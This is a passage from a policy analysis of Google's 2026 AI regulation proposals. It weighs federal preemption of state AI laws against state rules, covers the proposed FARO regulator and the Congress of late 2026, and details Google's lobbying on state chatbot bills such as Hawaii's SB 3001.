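Google asked for more federal regulation of everyday AI than the label "existing law" suggests. It opposed a new regulatory regime for these products, but it wanted federal rules requiring chatbots offered to children to carry persistent disclaimers, filter out sexual and romantic content, and avoid encouraging emotional dependency. Chatbots would also have to interrupt conversations about self-harm and direct the user to crisis services. Services that generate media would have to mark it with watermarks or secure records of its origin. Many of the chatbot rules resemble those in California's SB 243, which Google's broadest wording in 2025 could have overridden.

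### The missing request for preemption

The white paper does not use the words "preempt" or "patchwork". Google had used both in March 2025, when it called action on frontier models "properly a federal prerogative". Fifteen months later, it wanted Washington to be the "lead jurisdiction" on matters of national security, a term that, unlike "prerogative", allows other governments to work alongside it. Google noted that it had supported state laws requiring frontier frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. The white paper also omits Google's 2025 complaint about state-level fragmentation on privacy.

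This could mean that Google now accepts a continuing role for the states, which they have in some of its own examples. State supreme courts oversee state bar associations, and the Federal Power Act lets states act on the reliability of their electricity supply as long as they do not contradict NERC's standards. A FARO could similarly let states add requirements that do not conflict with its rules.

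But Google still says that the leading laboratories need "a unified framework" for safety, security, incident reporting and transparency. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover these subjects, and "unified" implies a federal ceiling here as it did in 2025. Google also had good reasons not to mention preemption by name. Preemption had lost badly in the Senate, and the June draft already contained a preemption clause, so Google could describe the federal rules it wanted and leave the argument over preemption to Congress. Google was also helping to write state chatbot bills (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*), so an open attack on state legislation would have been awkward.

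An express preemption clause might not be necessary. If Congress gave the FARO's rules the force of federal law, a court could find that they displaced conflicting state rules by implication. The stronger reading is therefore that Google still wants a single set of rules for frontier safety but has become less definite about the legal means. The evidence is weaker for everyday AI. For instance, Google does not explain whether California could keep SB 243's break reminders for minors if Congress passed a chatbot law that did not require them.

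### Who would control the FARO

*Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) makes the fullest case against the plan. Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, objects that the regulated companies would help fund the FARO, supply much of its expertise and sit on its board. Google wants that board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". Gondwe argues that a regulator with that instruction could come to treat caution as a threat to American competitiveness, even when the evidence about a model is incomplete.

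Google has not answered Gondwe directly, but the white paper partly addresses the criticism. The overseeing agency could veto the FARO's decisions, independent directors would balance the industry's representatives, and confidential reports would keep security weaknesses from attackers. These safeguards are reasonable, but a veto is more useful for blocking a bad rule than for getting the FARO to write a missing one. Google also does not say that the agency would receive the audit reports. Gondwe proposes a public-interest majority on the board, legally required funding with an independent administrator, public summaries of audits, and limits on officials moving between the FARO and its members. Google could accept all four without giving up its basic design, so its response would be a good test of how independent it wants the regulator to be.

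The objection also concerns the division between frontier and everyday AI. Google would create a new institution for cyberattacks and weapons, and leave most other harms to existing law. Gondwe replies that existing law works best when there is a specific act, an identifiable victim and a responsible party. A worker whose employer uses AI to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals may lose out through many small decisions, none of them clearly illegal. Google argues that lawmakers should adapt existing laws when evidence of harm appears. That is more persuasive for fraud, which is illegal with or without AI, than for gradual harms that nobody is required to measure.

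### Congress in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had pressed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act that month and wanted to add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The White House preferred a voluntary accord on frontier safety, which leading AI executives signed with Trump on 29 September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

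Maria Cantwell, who had helped remove the 2025 moratorium, set out a stricter approach on 7 October. Stiffler (2026) reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that her six-principle framework calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. It is an outline for legislation rather than a bill. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it also preempted state laws.

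The November midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. As the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, Cantwell is in line to lead it. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes, and Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) predicts that the threat of a veto will favor a lighter bill.

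Trahan has changed what she wants the FRONTIER Act to do. According to Broadband Breakfast, she called on 19 November for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. If Congress kept the June draft's 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents, New York could presumably keep its 72-hour limit. Deciding which laws are more protective could be difficult when a state is stricter on one point and looser on another. Google would get the national standard it has requested since 2025, but its frontier models would still face different rules in different states.

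## The case for one national rule, the objections, and Google's work in the states

Google and its chief executive have given three main reasons for a single national rule: differing state laws are costly, they weaken the United States against China, and national security is the federal government's responsibility. The cost argument could justify preempting almost any state AI law, while the security argument applies to only a few.

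### The cost of differing state laws

The cost argument is most convincing for model development. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the market for large models as national, because a developer spends heavily on training one model and then serves it cheaply to customers everywhere. Training separate versions for Illinois and Texas would make little sense, so one state's rule on training affects customers in every state. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) argues on behalf of startups that their main burden is inconsistency among state laws rather than any single rule, since a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations.

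The number of bills is a poor measure of that burden. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found only 210 bills that year that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Engine. Yet Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws enacted in 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. Many of the 2026 laws have little to do with companies like Google. For instance, at least six restrict how health insurers use AI.

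Only California, New York and Illinois have broad safety laws for frontier developers. Connecticut adopted just the whistleblower protections. Google also has to follow narrower laws, such as California's requirement that developers summarize their training data, but all of these laws together are still a small fraction of the 1,500 bills.

The three frontier laws are also similar. Illinois legislators based theirs largely on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois law's main addition is an annual independent third-party audit, required starting in 2028. A developer can hire that auditor without breaking the law in California or New York. A developer that reports every serious incident within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow will also meet any longer deadline. These are differences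 in strictness, and none of them forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's.

Chatbot laws come closer to a real conflict in how they treat age checks. Brennen found that Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strong age verification, while Hawaii's legislature wrote that regulation should avoid making companies collect identity documents. But this is a legislative finding, not a ban, so a company could still check ages wherever another state requires it.

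Supporters of preemption can reply that if companies follow the strictest rule everywhere, one state ends up governing the other forty-nine. This happened with Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food, which Congress overrode less than a month after it took effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins think congressional intervention makes sense when a state's rule is unusual, badly designed and likely to become the national standard. In 2025 they considered Colorado's AI Act the best candidate, but saw no sign of it spreading. Colorado has since replaced the act, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad state protections against algorithmic discrimination.

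Google does not appear to have published an estimate of what the differences between state laws cost it. A useful estimate would have to separate the cost of variation from the cost of regulation itself. An Illinois audit will cost money, for example, but Google's own FARO plan also includes annual audits, so the patchwork would add only the cost of meeting Illinois requirements that go beyond the federal audit. That cost is probably modest for frontier developers in 2026, though it could grow if more states add their own requirements.

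### Competition with China

Pichai's argument about China does not depend on state laws being very expensive. If the American lead is short, even a small delay could matter, and engineers who spend time on several reporting systems have less time for research.

There is little evidence of such a delay. Google does not appear to have identified a model that a state law held back. A researcher could compare release dates before and after a law took effect, but would have no unaffected group for comparison because the leading American developers all serve the same large states. The laws are also new, and the Illinois law does not take effect until January 2027. SB 53 seems unlikely to cause a large slowdown if, as Bullock observed, frontier developers were already publishing the protocols it requires. SB 1047, which could have barred a release, might have had a larger effect. The argument is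 therefore stronger against future state laws than against existing ones.

Federal control can cause delays too. Brennen notes that the Trump administration has recently restricted or delayed the release of advanced models on national security grounds. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, two national regulators that critics accuse of slowing innovation. A single regulator can become a bottleneck, and so could a FARO that verified safety practices before each release. Competition with China is a reason for light rules, whichever government writes them, because one strict federal regime could delay developers more than three light state ones.

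### Which laws the security argument covers

The security argument has better support. Federal agencies have classified intelligence and employ weapons specialists, while a state attorney general's office is poorly placed to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Fu and Phillips-Robins agree that the case for federal rules is strongest for general-purpose models and their extreme risks. They compare AI with nuclear power, where the federal regulator keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant, something most state agencies could not do.

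This reasoning applies to the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which deal with catastrophic risks. But those laws mainly require a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents. A state needs much less secret information to check whether a company kept its own promises than to decide whether a model is dangerous. Google could fairly reply that sending incident reports to several states might expose weaknesses to attackers, but Congress could address this by deciding where sensitive reports go and leaving the rest of the state laws alone.

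Laws on chatbots for children, hiring software or insurance decisions have little to do with national security. Fu and Phillips-Robins think states are better placed to regulate areas such as housing and insurance because they already know the local markets. Connecticut's whistleblower law is a borderline case, because an employee might report a security risk but states have long regulated employment. In *English v. General Electric*, the Supreme Court let a nuclear worker's state claim proceed.

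### What Congress did with earlier technologies

Congress has rarely removed state protections without replacing them, though opponents of preemption usually object that it could. When states began drafting their own nutrition labels in the late 1980s, food manufacturers asked for a national rule. The first Bush administration supported one only after legislators had written tough federal requirements that states could enforce but not change.

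Regulation of car emissions followed a similar course. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, over carmakers' opposition. They asked for national standards only once states such as New York and Pennsylvania were considering their own. Congress authorized federal rules in 1965. Two years later, it overrode the states' rules but allowed California to seek a waiver, an arrangement the industry could accept because it limited the number of standards to two.

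Air travel is a partial exception. In 1978 Congress reduced federal regulation of airlines and also barred states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services", but a federal agency continued to regulate safety. The Vermont case is less reassuring for critics of preemption, because it shows that a federal replacement can leave people with less protection. The federal labeling standard that replaced the state's law was far weaker.

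The Constitution may also limit preemption. As Fu and Phillips-Robins explain, the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct.

The objection applies fully to the 2025 moratorium and less to the national framework Google requested. But that framework was largely voluntary for frontier models, and replacing binding state laws with voluntary guidelines would come close to leaving a regulatory gap. The FARO plan answers the objection better because it includes binding rules.

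Opponents of preemption also value the states as testing grounds, and events of the past two years partly support this view. Colorado revised its broad law before other states had copied it, and California's lighter SB 53 became one of the models for the Great American AI Act draft.

The argument is weaker for model development than for uses of AI. A bad Colorado law on hiring software would do most of its harm in Colorado, while a bad California law on training would harm developers and customers across the country. This is a good reason to divide authority between development and use, which Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest as a starting point.

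### Google's role in the chatbot bills

Google has also sought more uniform rules in state legislatures. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, with changes that favored companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed inside another service. The bills also limited lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive let only the attorney general enforce them. Hawaii's bill required an operator to give minors extra disclosures only if it had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of their age.

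Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Transformer took their similar wording as a sign of coordination but did not establish who wrote the text, and Google did not answer its questions about the exemptions or its own role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade association that counts Google among its members, said he had seen no model bill and that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. In September, McQue reported for NPR that Google was helping to write chatbot safety laws, a larger role than publicly supporting bills. By then most of the six states had acted. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska among the states that had chatbot laws in June, when Hawaii's bill was awaiting the governor's signature.

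Google's aims are clearest in Hawaii, because the legislature publishes testimony. Google's statement for the 10 February hearing is in the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Google supported the bill, SB 3001, but asked for reminders to minors every three hours instead of every hour. The change would match California and New York and, Google said, avoid "an unworkable patchwork of laws across the 50 states".

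Google still supported the bill on 1 April, in a statement included in the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026), and asked for further changes. Governor Josh Green signed the final version on 14 July. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) gave Google much of what it had requested:

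| Google's request | The act as signed |
|---|---|
| Remind minors every three hours, not every hour | Hourly reminders and a notice at the start of each session, or a persistent disclaimer instead |
| Remove a provision that Google read as allowing private lawsuits | Creates no private right to sue |
| Leave out people who use a chatbot without an account | Covers only users with an account or profile |
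| Exclude AI features inside products such as Google Maps and Google Docs | No such exemption, but covers only "AI companions" with three listed traits |
| Delete a section that included limits on fostering emotional dependency in minors | Drops those limits, but bars outputs that discourage a minor from leaving |
| Replace the section on parental tools with a shorter one | Uses nearly the same words as Google's replacement |
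| Allow a year to prepare | Took effect when the governor signed it |

The wording on parental tools is so close to Google's that Google's text is the most likely source. But the match does not prove that Google caused these changes. Google filed its April statement late, so the committee may not have considered it, and other companies and associations also wanted the exemptions for business and customer service tools.

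Google's request about emotional dependency is in tension with its later white paper, which called for federal rules to stop chatbots from encouraging such dependency in children. Google asked for the whole section to be removed and gave no reason. It may have objected to vague drafting, since Hawaii's attorney general had pointed out that the bill did not define emotional dependency, though the attorney general proposed adding a definition.

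### Whether Google gained weaker rules

Critics think bills like these let legislators believe they have solved the problem. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, told Transformer that they would be "cementing the status quo". His colleague Mick Tobin urged Hawaii to adopt parts of a stricter bill, HB 1782, which had age checks and let families sue. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI accountability, told the legislature that California, Oregon and Washington all allow private lawsuits over chatbots. Jaisimha, who had worked at Microsoft and Amazon, said possible liability is a major consideration when a company decides whether to pay for a safety change.

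Companies object that private lawsuits can be frivolous, and Bagchi said there was no way to verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive". The privacy concern is serious, but it is not a reason to prevent families from suing when the company already knew the child's age.

The critics' concern about enforcement is well supported. Without private lawsuits, the law depends on Hawaii's consumer protection office to enforce it. The office asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, a lawyer and an investigator, but the signed act contains no appropriation.

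The evidence on coverage is mixed. Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska regulate any public service that mainly simulates human conversation, which Eichen and Leong call the broadest approach. The Gemini app seems to fall under such laws, though an AI feature in Google Docs might not. Hawaii's final act is narrower. It covers a system as an AI companion only if the system remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue on personal matters, so a general assistant could fall outside it.

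Google was nevertheless more willing to accept regulation than some of the industry's associations. In *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*, Bos (2026) opposed the bill on behalf of NetChoice but praised its disclosure and crisis provisions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association also opposed the bill and wanted its protections for minors to stop at age 13. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* describes the Chamber of Progress's campaign against AB 1064, a stricter companion chatbot bill in California. Overall, Google seems to have accepted real duties for chatbots but worked to narrow who must follow them and who can enforce them.

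### Frontier bills and uniformity without Congress

Google has been less open about frontier bills. It says it supported state frontier laws, which appear to be SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both became law in 2025, and Google does not appear to have publicly endorsed either while it was still a bill. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet had concentrated its New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, but that does not show which changes Alphabet wanted. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reported that New York lawmakers later dropped an audit requirement after negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. That does not establish what part, if any, Google played in the decision.

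OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, SB 315, before it passed. Google does not appear to have done so, although the bill's audits resemble those in Google's own plan. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, arguing that there were no certified auditors or settled safety standards yet. OpenAI still preferred federal rules, but a representative told Illinois senators that the company was open to a coordinated approach led by the states, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

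State legislators already coordinate to some extent. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private Signal group, "Frontier AI Legislators", whose members share and adapt bill language. Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three frontier laws "essentially a national framework", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the Illinois law adds to "an emerging patchwork". Crowell & Moring's description is more accurate for the basic duties, because a developer can build one compliance program around them and add the audit Illinois requires.

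Similar state laws therefore weaken the claim that only Congress can reduce the patchwork. Google itself assumed in Hawaii that one legislature could fix a mismatch by copying two others. But legislators can depart from a shared model whenever they choose. Illinois added audits to the model it borrowed, and by July 2026 California was considering whether to require risk assessments before companies release companion chatbots. A federal ceiling would stop states from adding such requirements, which Google cannot ensure through state lobbying, however many legislatures adopt its preferred wording.
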